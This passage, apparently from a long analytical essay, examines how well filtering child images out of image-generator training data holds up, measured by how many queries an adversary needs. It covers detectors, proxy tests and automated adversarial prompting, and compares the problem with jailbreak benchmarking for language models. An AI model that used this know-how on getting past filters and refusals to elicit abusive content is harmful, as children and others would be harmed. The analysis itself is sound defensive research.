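If N queries in a row fail, the upper limit for r at 95% confidence is the success rate at which that would happen only 5% of the time, so it satisfies (1 − r)ᴺ = 0.05. Higher rates are excluded because they make N failures even less likely. This is the equation that defines Q, with N in place of n, so Q equals N when r is at its upper limit.

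A run of N failures therefore supports only the claim that Q is at least N. After 100 failures, r could be as high as 3% and Q as low as 100. After 900 failures, those limits are 0.33% and 900.

Medical researchers have the same problem with rare side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that when a trial detects no cases of a side effect, researchers can't conclude that the treatment doesn't cause it. They should ask how many patients the trial included and how thoroughly anyone looked for the side effect. For larger trials, the paper recommends the "rule of three", which puts the upper limit on the side effect's rate at 3 divided by the number of patients. The same approximation makes Q roughly 3 divided by r.

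To show that an adversary would need 126 million queries, a developer has to make about 126 million queries and see all of them fail, which takes as much computing as the attack itself.

Researchers can calculate the probability that a language model will produce an exact passage without waiting for it to do so, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) worked with probabilities between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹ for passages from books. At 10⁻²¹, Q is about 3 × 10²¹, and an adversary who made 1,000 queries a second would need almost seven times the age of the universe. Nobody can make the same calculation for "a picture of a bicycle", because countless different images fit that description and someone has to look at an image to decide whether it does.

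Researchers can also extrapolate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated each query's chance of producing a harmful answer, and used the ten most dangerous queries in a small test to predict how dangerous the worst query in a much larger set would be. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

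This is impressive, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety claim, and the forecasts are sensitive to which queries are in the small test. They also rely on later queries being of the same kind as the earlier ones. The method needs some measurable risk to start from, too. Most of the experiments used probabilities read directly from the language model, but a run of failed images provides only zeros.

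### Why a small Q counts for more than a large one

Each of these measurements covers one strategy, and an adversary might use a better one. The Q of any tested strategy is therefore an upper limit on the Q of the best strategy. Finding a strategy that needs 12 queries shows that the best one needs 12 or fewer, but if every strategy researchers try needs 100,000, the best one might also need 100,000, or it might need only 5.

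This makes a small Q strong evidence against a defence. The errors described above rarely change that conclusion. With 23 successes in 100 images, for example, Q might be 18 instead of 12, but an adversary could make either number of queries quickly. A large Q is much weaker evidence that a defence works, even when researchers have generated enough images to measure it accurately. Creţu and colleagues likewise consider the number of queries good enough to show that a defence fails, but not clearly good enough to show that one succeeds. They call for ways to measure how much of the space of possible strategies a test has covered.

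A small Q is evidence against a filter only for the concept that the researchers tested and the judge they used. A model that readily produces a child wearing glasses may produce the unwanted concept itself less readily.

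## How completely can a concept be removed from a training set?

OpenAI checked 1,024 images from GLIDE's filtered training data and found no people. Children are harder to filter out because a detector has to detect people and also estimate their ages. Before training their own models, Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 automatic child detectors, and none found every child.

### The labelled images

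To measure a detection rate, meaning the share of images showing a concept that a detector finds, researchers need images that people have already labelled. Kireev, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild*, describe how they made most of the labels for this test. (All six of them also worked on the Creţu study.)

The researchers began with CC3M, a Google collection of 3.3 million web images with tidied captions, and managed to download about 2.27 million. A program that recognises people found someone in 42% of these, and the researchers drew 10,000 images at random from that group. Two of them checked every image and labelled it "Child" if, going by apparent age alone, someone in it was more likely than not under 18. They agreed that 1,675 images showed a child and 8,262 didn't, but couldn't agree on the other 63.

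Creţu and colleagues followed the same procedure for 2,000 images from LAION-Face, a collection of web images that contain faces, with captions left largely as they were. Of these, 237 showed a child, 1,748 didn't, and 15 remained in dispute.

### What the detectors found

Some detectors use only the image. Most of these estimate people's ages from their faces, while others are general models that answer questions about a picture. Other detectors use only the caption, either by searching it for words on a list or by asking a large language model whether it suggests a child. The rest use both the image and the caption. For each kind, the table shows the detector with the highest detection rate, along with its false positive rate, the share of images without a child that it flagged.

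| What the detector reads | CC3M: detected | CC3M: false positives | LAION-Face: detected | LAION-Face: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | 58.8% | 5.9% | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| Image | 87.9% | 10.9% | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| Both | 93.9% | 35.0% | 92.4% | 13.3% |

A variant of the best CC3M detector, with a different language model inside it, did very slightly better, finding 94.0% with 32.4% false positives.

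A developer can usually make a detector find more of the target images by setting it to flag more doubtful cases, but false positives rise quickly. Kireev and colleagues tested a commercial service that estimates age from faces. It found 64.1% of the child images with 5.1% false positives. Setting it to count older-looking people as possible children could raise detection to 74.9%, but with 5.5 times as many false positives. At the most extreme setting, it found 84.5% of the child images and flagged 72.1% of the images without a child.

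The detection rates in the table are less certain than they look. The LAION-Face result is based on only 237 images of children, and the best detector missed 18 of them. The 95% confidence interval for its detection rate, by Wilson's formula, is about 88% to 95%. On CC3M, the question-answering model inside the best detector had been trained on 1,983 of the 10,000 test images, though for a different task. When Creţu and colleagues excluded those images, the detection rates changed by no more than 2 or 3 percentage points.

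A detector's performance also varies between datasets. The detector that found 93.9% of child images in CC3M found only 87.3% in LAION-Face. A developer therefore can't rely on a published detection rate and has to label a sample of its own data.

### Why using both image and caption helps

A caption may mention something that the image detector overlooked, or leave out something that the image shows. The simplest way to use both is to remove an image if either the caption detector or the image detector flags it.

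In the test by Kireev and colleagues, the caption detector found 45.9% of the child images, the image detector found 64.1%, and the two together found 75.3%. If their mistakes had been independent, together they would have found about 81%, so they must have tended to miss the same images. Their false positives hardly overlapped, so the combined false positive rate was 8.2%, almost the sum of the separate rates of 3.3% and 5.1%.

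For their best CC3M detector, Creţu and colleagues started with a question-answering model that, given both image and caption, found 89.8% of the child images and wrongly flagged 13.0% of the others. Adding a search of the caption for a long list of words raised these figures to 93.9% and 35.0%. In the test set, the search found about 69 more child images and added about 1,800 false positives, or 26 for each extra find. It matches strings of letters even inside longer words, so a similar filter for cats would flag every caption containing the word "education".

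The trade-off was worse on LAION-Face, where the same addition found about 4 more child images in the test set and wrongly flagged about 250 others.

Creţu and colleagues wanted to remove as many child images as possible, so they accepted false positives. Their filter removed 27.2% of CC3M, and roughly three-quarters of those images had no child in them. Losing so many unrelated images can make the resulting model worse at other subjects.

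### How many images remain

The number of images that a filter leaves behind is

images in the collection × share showing the concept × share of those that the detector misses.

For CC3M, about 41.9% of the 2,267,817 images contain people, 16.9% of those show a child, and the detector misses 6.1% of the child images:

2,267,817 × 0.419 × 0.169 × 0.061 ≈ 9,800.

This is a minimum, because it leaves out any children in the images where the first program found no people.

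LAION-Face is about 15 times larger. Creţu and colleagues judged the best detector too expensive to run on it, so they used the same one as for CC3M, which misses 12.7% of the child images there:

34,325,695 × 0.119 × 0.127 ≈ 519,000.

That estimate comes from only 30 missed images among the 1,985 with agreed labels, so the true number could plausibly be between about 360,000 and 740,000.

A model's ability to draw a concept may depend more on the share of training images that still show it than on their number, as Friedrich and colleagues found for unsafe images. By share, the filter did better on CC3M, where it cut child images from about 7% to 0.6%, than on LAION-Face, where it cut them from 12% to 2%.

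Commercial models train on much larger collections. LAION-2B-en, an English-language collection that developers often use for image generators, has about two billion images. If 7% of them show children, as in CC3M, a detector that misses 6.1% of those would leave about 8.5 million in the training set. To leave only 9,800, it could miss no more than 1 in 14,000. The best detectors in the benchmark miss about 1 in 16. *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) concludes that current detectors are not accurate enough to filter children comprehensively from large training sets.

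A developer would also struggle to show that a detector was that good. By the rule of three, they would have to test it on about 43,000 labelled child images without a miss to establish a miss rate of 1 in 14,000. People would have to look through around 600,000 images to collect that many.

### What labelling costs

The best detector for LAION-Face combines the commercial age estimator with a language model that explains its reasoning before it answers. It takes 7.5 seconds per image, nearly all of it spent on the language model, while the age estimator accounts for nearly all of the money. Creţu and colleagues put the bill for the whole collection at $23,400. Labelling the images one after another at that speed would take about 2,980 days, or eight years. (Their paper gives 11,920 days, four times what its own timing implies.)

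The researchers instead used a detector that runs on their own hardware. It took nine days on eight A100s, processors common in data centres.

Creţu and colleagues estimate that labeling the two billion images of LAION-2B-en one at a time would take between 10 and 476 years, depending on the detector. At the speed achieved on LAION-Face, a thousand A100s could run the faster detector on two billion images in about four days. Filtering the 800 million image-text pairs used to train Microsoft's image generator would take about 40,000 processor-hours, roughly a fifth of what Microsoft used to train the model, although the processors may not be comparable. This is a substantial expense, but a company that can afford to train such a model can probably afford to filter its data this way.

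The more accurate detector is harder to scale up. At the same average price per image, running it on two billion images would cost about $1.4 million, and the language model's provider limits how quickly customers can send requests.

If a concept is very rare, checking the flagged images becomes a problem too. Amazon scanned billions of publicly available items for possible child sexual abuse material and removed 1,098,047 of them before training its models. Human reviewers later confirmed only 4,376, so 99.60% were false positives. According to NDTV Profit's *Amazon Found High Volume Of Child Sex Abuse Material*, the tool compared each item with a database of known illegal material, and a company spokesperson called the approach "deliberately cautious". Comparing items with a database is a different task from finding children.

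Even so, if Amazon scanned two billion items, it wrongly flagged only about 1 in 1,800. When almost nothing in a collection shows the concept, even a tiny false positive rate produces far more false alarms than correct detections. Losing a million items barely affects a collection that large, but Amazon had also reported them all to the US clearinghouse for such material and had to retract nearly 1.1 million reports. Amazon says it has since improved its detection. It gives no detection rate, so its figures don't show how much illegal material the scan missed.

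### When the definition is unclear

These calculations depend on people agreeing about what counts as an example of the concept. For children, they mostly do. Kireev and colleagues report an agreement score of about 0.98 between their two labellers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The score is consistent with the 63 images the labellers still disagreed on after discussion, so their initial agreement was probably lower.

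Even for children, though, the detection rate depends on the definition. Creţu and colleagues discuss a similar test by Caetano and colleagues, in which question-answering models detected 99.0% of the child images. That test used a narrower definition of "child" and a more limited selection of images, so its higher rate isn't evidence of a better detector.

"Unsafe" is much less clear. Friedrich and colleagues ran four safety classifiers on 1.5 million real photographs and on the 7.94 million images used in their main training experiments, which were all made by other image generators. The table shows the share of images that each classifier labeled unsafe.

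| Classifier | Generated images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 1.21% | 0.94% |
| ShieldGemma | 1.72% | 1.07% |
| Stable Diffusion Safety Checker | 2.43% | 1.18% |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 12.76% | 3.38% |

Filtering with LlavaGuard would remove 96,000 of the generated images, while filtering with LlamaGuard-3 would remove about a million. This tenfold difference between classifiers is larger than the difference between the best and worst results in the child-detection table.

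The classifiers differ in which images they flag, not just in how many. The overlap figures that Friedrich and colleagues report imply that each of the other three classifiers, including the strictest, flagged fewer than half of the 96,000 images that LlavaGuard classified as unsafe.

The classifiers mostly flag different real photographs, so Friedrich and colleagues' conclusion that they agree much more closely on real photographs holds only for the number of images flagged. The four rates for photographs add up to 6.6%, and at least one classifier flagged 6.1% of the photographs, so two or more can have flagged at most about 0.5% of them.

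Human judgement can help in choosing a classifier. For *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people independently labelled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe, then settled their differences by discussion. Three classifiers matched their final labels 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of the time. The Stable Diffusion Safety Checker, one of the four classifiers that Friedrich and colleagues used, scored lowest. The two people had an agreement score of 0.79 before discussion, so another pair might well have labelled some images differently.

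The number of unsafe images a filter leaves behind depends on how "unsafe" is defined, and there is no agreed definition. Friedrich and colleagues removed every image that LlavaGuard flagged from a set of generated images, which left 7.85 million. Of these, 7,122 were unsafe if all three of the other classifiers had to flag an image, and about 1.15 million were unsafe if one was enough.

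## How many queries did it take after images of children were filtered out?

The filter that Creţu and colleagues chose left about 9,800 images of children in CC3M and about 519,000 in LAION-Face. The filter could still have worked, because a model might need more examples than that to learn what a child looks like. To test this, the researchers trained models on the filtered and unfiltered collections, prompted each model for a child wearing glasses, and had 1,135 people judge the images. They presented the results at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026.

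### Why glasses?

A child wearing glasses is a proxy concept, a harmless concept that researchers test in place of one that is illegal or unethical to generate. The unwanted concept here combines a child with sexual content, and Creţu and colleagues replaced the sexual content with glasses. They reasoned that both can change how recognisable a person is and whether a viewer takes that person for a child. Any eyewear counted as glasses, including sunglasses and goggles.

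The proxy tests the right kind of ability, since the model has to combine a child with something else. But glasses are probably easy to add, because they cover a small part of the face and plenty of adults in the training images wear them. Some of the child images that the detector missed probably show glasses too, so the filtered models may have had a few direct examples of the combination. A developer would try to remove every direct example of the unwanted concept. The proxy's result therefore does not apply directly to the real target, which is likely to be harder.

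Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that the models' abilities may differ between the two concepts. Their test covers only pictures that contain faces, and many of those show no body. A closer proxy would have to be more complex, and small models might fail to draw it even without filtering, which would leave no baseline for comparison. *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) calls for proxy datasets to study how well partial filtering works. WebWire's July 2026 press release, *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, describes a way to test a model for harmful capabilities without generating any output, which may eventually make proxies unnecessary.

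### Pairs of models

The researchers used the design of Stable Diffusion 1 and trained the denoising network from scratch, with the usual ready-made text encoder and autoencoder. Training each main model took about five days on four processors, or roughly 480 processor-hours, compared with tens of thousands for the original Stable Diffusion. The images were 256 by 256 pixels, which is low resolution by commercial standards, but the test only required models that could draw a recognisable child.

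A filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart differ only in their training data, so they often generate nearly the same image from the same prompt and starting noise. The background, clothing and pose match, but the person in the filtered model's image looks older. This difference is much easier to attribute to the filter than differences between the commercial releases of Stable Diffusion were.

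For the main comparison, the researchers used heuristic prompting, in which a person writes descriptions based on knowledge of the subject. They used all 900 prompts on the filtered model and a random 100 of them on the unfiltered one.

The raters came from many countries and were aged 18 to 83. The researchers told them only that they were labelling images. Each rater saw 12 images from one model and one prompting method, so nobody could mark down a filtered model's image by comparing it with an unfiltered model's. The drawback is that different people judged different models, although the statistical analysis allows for differences in how lenient raters were.

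### The result

| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Queries for a 95% chance of success (Q), filtered model | 12 | 9 |
| Success rate per query that this implies | 22% to 24% | 28% to 31% |
| Drop in raters' confidence after filtering, in points | 2.38 | 2.06 |
| Average apparent age in successful images, unfiltered model | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Average apparent age in successful images, filtered model | 15.0 | 15.4 |

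An adversary who let a program revise the prompts would need slightly fewer queries.

Creţu and colleagues report the unfiltered models' results only in a graph. Koltermann, writing for Creţu's research institute, says filtering added up to about 10 queries, which implies that the unfiltered CC3M model needed about 2. On LAION-Face, filtering can't have added more than 8, because even a perfect model needs one query. Raters were about equally confident in the two unfiltered models' images, so the unfiltered LAION-Face model probably needed 2 or 3.

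A Q of 2 requires a success rate of at least 78%. If that Q is right for CC3M, the filter eliminated at least two-thirds of the successes. Nearly one query in four still succeeded, and at that rate a few more queries make up for the lower success rate.

The figure of 10 extra queries is for an easy target, however. Suppose an unfiltered model drew a harder concept only 1% of the time, and filtering cut that by 70%, to 0.3%. Q would rise from 299 to 998, an increase of about 700 queries. The filter would be no more effective proportionally, but at five seconds an image, the adversary would need about an extra hour instead of an extra minute. The proportional cut might also be larger or smaller for a harder concept, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

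Sampling error matters less. The 95% range for Q is about 10 to 14 on CC3M and 8 to 10 on LAION-Face, and even 14 queries are far too few to delay a determined person.

### What the confidence scores add

Raters scored images from −3 to 3, giving positive scores to those they thought showed a child wearing glasses. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical image from an unfiltered model scored about 1.4 on CC3M and 1.6 on LAION-Face. Filtering lowered these scores by 2.38 and 2.06 points, to about −1 and −0.5. This means raters thought a typical image probably showed a child wearing glasses if it came from an unfiltered model, but probably didn't if it came from a filtered one.

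These drops are large on a scale that spans six points, and they are very unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 2.1 to 2.7 points on CC3M and 1.8 to 2.4 on LAION-Face. The researchers also adjusted for how realistic, strange or well made each image looked, so a general loss of picture quality doesn't explain the drops.

These averages show how much the filter changed the models' output, but they aren't enough to judge whether it worked, because an adversary can discard the typical images and keep the best one. Some of the filtered models' images were entirely convincing. Among the examples that Creţu and colleagues print, one from the filtered CC3M model has a median score of 3, and one from the filtered LAION-Face model has a median of 2.5. Q measures how many queries someone would need to get such an image.

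### Older faces

In the successful images, people looked about 7.5 years old on average with the unfiltered models and about 15 with the filtered models. After adjusting for style, quality and differences between raters, Creţu and colleagues estimate that filtering raised the average apparent age by 7.9 years on CC3M and 7.3 on LAION-Face.

These averages include only images that a rater counted as showing a child, so the shift across all of the output, including people who looked like adults, is almost certainly larger. The researchers print seven matched pairs of images for each dataset, with the lowest and highest age that any rater gave. Every rater put the person under 18 in 12 of the 14 images from the unfiltered models, but in only one of the 14 images that the filtered models made from the same prompts and noise. Every rater saw an adult in seven of the filtered models' images. In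 the other six, the estimates fell on both sides of 18, and for one image they ranged from 11 to 27.

Creţu and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the change in age, so the proportions may not hold for all the images. Still, the examples suggest that the filtered models had learned mostly about older children. A detector probably misses teenagers who could pass for adults more often than it misses toddlers, so more images of teenagers would have remained in the training data. The many training images of adults in glasses would then have made the generated children look even older.

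For a developer, an image of someone who looks 15 is a failure of the filter, because a filter that only makes the children look older has not removed the concept. But the pictures that count as successes on the filtered model, where Q is 12, are rather different from those that count on the unfiltered one, where Q is 2.

A stricter age limit would therefore raise Q. If everyone counted as a child looked 17 or younger, the published average apparent age of 15.0 means that at most a third of the filtered models' successes on CC3M can have come from children who looked 11 or younger. With 11 as the limit, the success rate would be no more than about 8%, and Q would be at least 37. Similar reasoning gives a Q of no more than about 9 for the unfiltered model. The filter would then look more effective in absolute terms, though 37 queries still take only about three minutes.

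### Borderline judgments

A judge could also be stricter about criteria other than age, for example by rejecting some of the images that raters were only "slightly confident" about. Some of the successful images might be drawings or pictures of dolls, which the definition of a child allows. For some kinds of prompt, successful images from the filtered models were more likely to look like artwork or dolls than those from the unfiltered models, so requiring photographs would probably raise Q as well.

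The table shows what Q would be if a stricter judge rejected various shares of the successes, starting from success rates of 23% and 30%.

| Share of successes rejected | Q on CC3M | Q on LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 9 |
| Half | 25 | 19 |
| Three-quarters | 51 | 39 |
| Nine-tenths | 129 | 99 |
| 99 in 100 | about 1,300 | about 1,000 |

So the exact value of Q depends heavily on the judge, but the filter is weak regardless. Even if only one success in a hundred were good enough, an adversary could generate the necessary images in about two hours.

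Raters may also have mistaken drawn adults for children. The main comparison had no control, such as images meant to show adults in glasses, to measure the raters' false positive rate. If raters took one adult in ten for a child and never missed a real success, the true success rate on CC3M would be about 14% rather than 23%, and Q would be 20. Mistakes could explain the whole result only if raters made them on nearly a quarter of all images. That seems unlikely because some images convinced almost everyone, but mistakes could still account for a good part of the apparent successes, since so many faces look close to 18.

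### Would larger models behave the same way?

Creţu and colleagues tested one model design, at low resolution, on two collections that are small by commercial standards. They expect the result to carry over to newer versions of Stable Diffusion because filtering changes the data, not the model's design. This is reasonable, but their experiment didn't test it. Newer models follow prompts more closely, which might help an adversary get an image of a child from the few examples left after filtering. Higher resolution could also change how raters judge the images, since a sharper face gives them more detail for estimating age.

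The researchers also argue that their CC3M results give an upper limit on how hard it would be to elicit images of children from larger models. At the same detection rate, filtering would leave more images of children in a larger collection, and a model trained on it should generalise better. The lower Q on LAION-Face is weak support for this argument because the two collections differ in more than size. The argument also assumes that the developer of a larger model uses a detector no better than theirs. A company that could pay people to check its images might leave far fewer images of children in its training data.

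Another limit is that the query tests used only one filtered model per dataset. Retraining the same model with different initial parameters would give somewhat different images, and the researchers can't say how much Q would vary between training runs. Random differences between runs could easily account for the gap between a Q of 12 and a Q of 9, but they would have to be enormous to turn a Q of 12 into one of several thousand.

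### What a defender of filtering can answer

Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering out images of children gives limited protection to closed-weight models and none to open-weight models. They base the conclusion about open-weight models on separate tests in which they trained the filtered models further. About closed-weight models, Creţu told Koltermann that filtering makes such images harder to generate, but "not hard enough to stop a determined user".

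A defender could reply that no company relies on the filter alone. Runway, which makes image and video generators, describes data filtering as one of several measures in *Our Approach to Child Safety*. On a closed-weight service, each extra query gives the company another chance to notice what the user is doing. Suppose the company catches half of all attempts and permanently excludes anyone it catches. An adversary would then have a 44% chance of getting an image before being caught if the success rate were 78%, but a 19% chance if it were 23%. The filter would therefore more than halve the number of adversaries who succeed, even though it looks almost useless alone.

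This seems to me the best case for filtering, though it depends on the company really being able to keep people out.

Creţu and colleagues doubt that small barriers will deter people this motivated, who may return under other accounts. They agree that someone should measure how filtering works alongside other safeguards, which their experiment didn't do.

A defender could also say that the experiment tested the wrong filter. Runway says it keeps sexual content involving minors or adults out of its training data, and Black Forest Labs also removes sexual material. A model trained that way would still learn what children look like, but it would learn much less sexual content to combine with them. The child-filtering experiment gives little evidence of how many queries such a model would withstand, and its proxy couldn't be used to measure this because it didn't involve filtering out images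 of glasses.

Finally, the detectors may improve. Creţu and colleagues accept that a filter might not need to be perfect, since removing enough images could make it impossible to get the concept by prompting alone. They suggest finding out which images contribute most to a model's ability to depict children, because a distant figure in a crowd may contribute far less than a portrait. Kale and colleagues, some of whom work at Thorn, list the effect of partial filtering first among 15 open problems in child safety. Untested filters might do better than the one Creţu and colleagues tested, which was among the most thorough they could find and took about a dozen queries to get around.

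## How much does the way of prompting matter?

The dozen queries came from heuristic prompting, which is limited by the knowledge of the person writing the prompts. Creţu and colleagues also tested adversarial prompting, in which a program revises the prompt based on the images the model returns. This requires less knowledge but many queries to the model.

How much a better prompt can achieve depends on the safeguard. Rewording a request can get it past a prompt filter, but with data filtering, a prompt can only draw on what the model learned from the images that were left in. That may be why OpenAI's researchers never got a recognisable person from the filtered version of GLIDE. The filter in the Creţu study missed thousands of images of children, so a search for better prompts could draw on those. But heuristic prompting already needed only 12 queries on CC3M, so a search could save at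 most 11.

### The measured difference

Adversarial prompting lowered Q from 12 to 9 on CC3M and from 9 to 7 on LAION-Face. The underlying success rates rose from roughly 23% to 30% on CC3M and from roughly 30% to 37% on LAION-Face.

| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Q, heuristic prompting | 12 | 9 |
| 95% range | about 10 to 14 | about 8 to 10 |
| Q, adversarial prompting | 9 | 7 |
| 95% range | about 7 to 13 | about 5 to 10 |

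The ranges treat the images as independent. They are wider for adversarial prompting because raters judged only 100 of its images per dataset, rather than 900. If the two methods were equally good, a gap as large as the one on CC3M would still arise about one time in six. The result for LAION-Face is about as uncertain, but a similar gap on both datasets is harder to attribute to chance.

The raters' confidence scores are more sensitive than a count of successes. On the scale from −3 to 3, images from adversarial prompting scored about 0.5 points higher than those from heuristic prompting on CC3M and 0.3 higher on LAION-Face. Creţu and colleagues compared each method only with the unfiltered model, so they give no significance test for these gaps. A rough calculation from their standard errors puts the gap at about three standard errors on CC3M and two on LAION-Face, so chance alone probably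 doesn't explain the gaps.

The filter still had a clear effect with adversarial prompting. In the successful images, people looked about 6.5 years older with the filtered models than with the unfiltered ones. With heuristic prompting, the difference was 7 to 8 years.

Adversarial prompting was not run on the unfiltered models, so it is unknown how many more queries an adversary using it needs when a model is filtered. This matters little here, because the unfiltered models needed so few queries anyway, but it could matter a lot for a concept that is hard to generate even without filtering.

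### The hidden cost of the search

A bigger problem is that the two values of Q count different things. With heuristic prompting, raters saw every image that the filtered model generated, so a Q of 12 means 12 queries. With adversarial prompting, each run of the search generated about 200 images, according to the paper's appendix. An automatic labeller then marked those that appeared to show a child wearing glasses, and the program passed only one of the marked images to the raters.

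A Q of 9 therefore means nine chosen images from nine runs.

| | Images judged | Images generated |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M, heuristic | 12 | 12 |
| CC3M, adversarial | 9 | about 1,800 |
| LAION-Face, heuristic | 9 | 9 |
| LAION-Face, adversarial | 7 | about 1,400 |

At five seconds an image, 1,800 queries take two and a half hours. On a service that allowed 100 images a day, they would take 18 days.

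These totals probably overstate what an adversary would need, because someone who checked each image as it arrived could stop at the first success. If only 1.5% of the images generated during a search were successes, a run of 200 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one. Judging by the published results, adversarial prompting could take anywhere from a handful of queries to well over a thousand.

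They also don't show that the search found better prompts. Q would probably have fallen for heuristic prompting too if the same automatic labeller had screened those images and raters had seen only the ones it approved. Screening alone might account for the whole drop from 12 to 9.

The labeller was not very reliable, though. It had classified every image from the adversarial runs as a child wearing glasses, but the human raters agreed only about 30% of the time on CC3M and 37% on LAION-Face. This is a common problem, because a search for images that a labeller classifies as matches will also find images it misclassifies. If Creţu and colleagues had used the labeller instead of human raters for the final judgement, the success rate would have been 100% and Q would have been 1.

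Creţu and colleagues introduced adversarial prompting to test whether automation could replace writing and trying many prompts by hand. They found that it can, since a program with access only to the model's images got past the filter. A defence therefore can't rely on adversaries lacking knowledge or patience. The experiment doesn't show that the program needs fewer queries than a person.

### One search, many images

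An adversary only has to search for a prompt once and can then reuse it. If a search takes 200 queries and finds a prompt that works 60% of the time, each image then takes 1.7 queries on average, compared with 4.3 at a success rate of 23%. The search therefore reduces the total number of queries only if the adversary wants more than about 75 images.

The experiment can't show whether 60% is realistic, because raters saw only one image from each run. Friedrich and colleagues provide some evidence on how much prompts differ. They ran 256 test prompts through a model 16 times each, with different starting noise. They had removed every image that their main classifier labeled unsafe from the model's training data. About 57% of the prompts never produced an unsafe image, 40% sometimes did, and 2% always did.

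The average rate was 15.6%. If every prompt had worked at that rate, only about 7% of them would have failed 16 times in a row, so the prompts must have differed widely. (Some of the 57% might still work eventually, since 16 failures in a row don't rule that out.)

An adversary can benefit from this variation without any program, by reusing the prompts that work. By these figures, a prompt that has just produced an unsafe image will do so again at least a third of the time on average, more than twice the rate for a prompt picked at random. Basing Q on random prompts therefore means assuming an adversary who never learns from the results, which is unrealistic for anyone who wants more than one image.

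### Ordinary prompts and adversarial prompts

Whether a prompt asks for unwanted content matters much more than whether the prompting is heuristic or adversarial. Friedrich and colleagues trained seven models on data with different shares of unsafe images, then gave each model 1,000 ordinary prompts and 9,000 that asked for unsafe content. They call the unsafe prompts adversarial, but no program revised them in response to the images. Many of the prompts came from platforms where people share generated pictures, so they are closer to the heuristic prompting in the Creţu study.

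The table shows the share of images that the main classifier called unsafe for the four models trained on about eight million images.

| Unsafe images in training data | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

With ordinary prompts, about 1% of generated images were unsafe, whatever the training data contained. The model trained on the most unsafe images had the lowest rate, at 5 in 1,000, and the model trained on none had 12 in 1,000, but these differences are well within chance. With adversarial prompts, every model produced unsafe images far more often, and the rate clearly depended on the training data.

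A developer who tested only ordinary prompts therefore could not tell whether filtering had worked. When the classifier calls 1% of images unsafe, Q is 299 for getting any such image, and the developer would find roughly that value for both filtered and unfiltered models. With the adversarial prompts, Q is 15 for the model trained on no unsafe images and 9 for the model whose training data was 9.6% unsafe images. Ordinary prompts would make both models look about 20 to 30 times harder to misuse than they are.

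Friedrich and colleagues' conclusion that the effect of the training data is "exclusively adversarial" is a little too strong. Under adversarial prompts, the rate for the model trained on no unsafe images was about a third lower than for the model trained on 5% unsafe images. If filtering also cut the rate under ordinary prompts by about a third, from 1% to 0.65%, a test with 1,000 prompts per model would usually miss the difference, and detecting it reliably would take about 10,000. Even that might not be enough, because Friedrich and colleagues attribute the 1% to classifier noise, and filtering the training data can't remove false alarms.

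Whatever the explanation, the benefit to ordinary users is at most small. Tests with ordinary prompts can still measure how often people come across unsafe images by accident, but they don't measure how well a filter withstands an adversary.

The overall rate also depends on the mix of prompts. The model trained on no unsafe images has an overall rate of 16.6% on a test where nine-tenths of the prompts were adversarial. With equal numbers of ordinary and adversarial prompts, its rate would be just under 10%. Two developers could publish very different rates for equally robust models because they chose different mixes.

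### What a fair count includes

Research on language models has the same difficulty when comparing jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to answer requests that it should refuse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one method succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. The first method had 392 attempts at each request, and the researchers who tested it used only the most promising answer. The second method had only one attempt per request. With 392 attempts, even a method that works 1% of the time would succeed at least once on 98% of requests.

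Chouldechova and colleagues then sampled 50 varied answers to each of 160 plainly worded requests, and at least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on the same model, although with a different judge. Much of the apparent effect of skilful prompting may therefore come from repeated attempts.

The number of attempts can change which method looks better. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared a method that repeatedly rewrites the request with one that uses a fixed template. Rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests and the template on 32%, but rewriting could generate up to 25 answers per request and the template only one. When each could generate up to five, rewriting succeeded on 16% of requests and the template on 66%. The researchers also cut the number of separate rewriting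 searches from five to one, so the limit on answers may not explain the whole reversal.

A fair count of queries to an image generator should cover every image it generates, including those that a search uses to improve its prompt and those that a labeller rejects. It should also report the number of images needed for the first success separately from the number needed for each later one, since a search needs many images to reach the first but may need few for the rest. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting the use of other models too, because two methods that generate the same number of answers can need very different amounts of computing.

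They also suggest plotting success against the number of attempts instead of reporting a single rate. In the Creţu study, such a curve would show how likely each method was to produce a convincing image within 10, 100 or 1,000 queries. Heuristic prompting would probably lead at first, and adversarial prompting might catch up. Running both methods on the unfiltered model as well would show how many more queries each method needed because of the filter.

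The judge needs to be checked separately for each prompting method. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and a judge is right about 80% of each system's answers. Because the judge overcounts successes for one system and undercounts them for the other, the measured rates are 60% and 46%. That 14-point gap is twice the seven-point gap between heuristic and adversarial prompting. In the Creţu study, people could well make different mistakes on the two sets of images, because an automatic labeller selected the images in only one set, and those it mislabelled may be unusually ambiguous to people too.

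Heuristic prompting also takes time that a Q of 12 doesn't include, because someone had to think of the descriptions and work out which ones were worth trying. An adversary might prefer a program that runs unattended for two and a half hours to an afternoon of writing prompts, even if the program needs 150 times as many queries.

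## How does the composition of the training data change the result?

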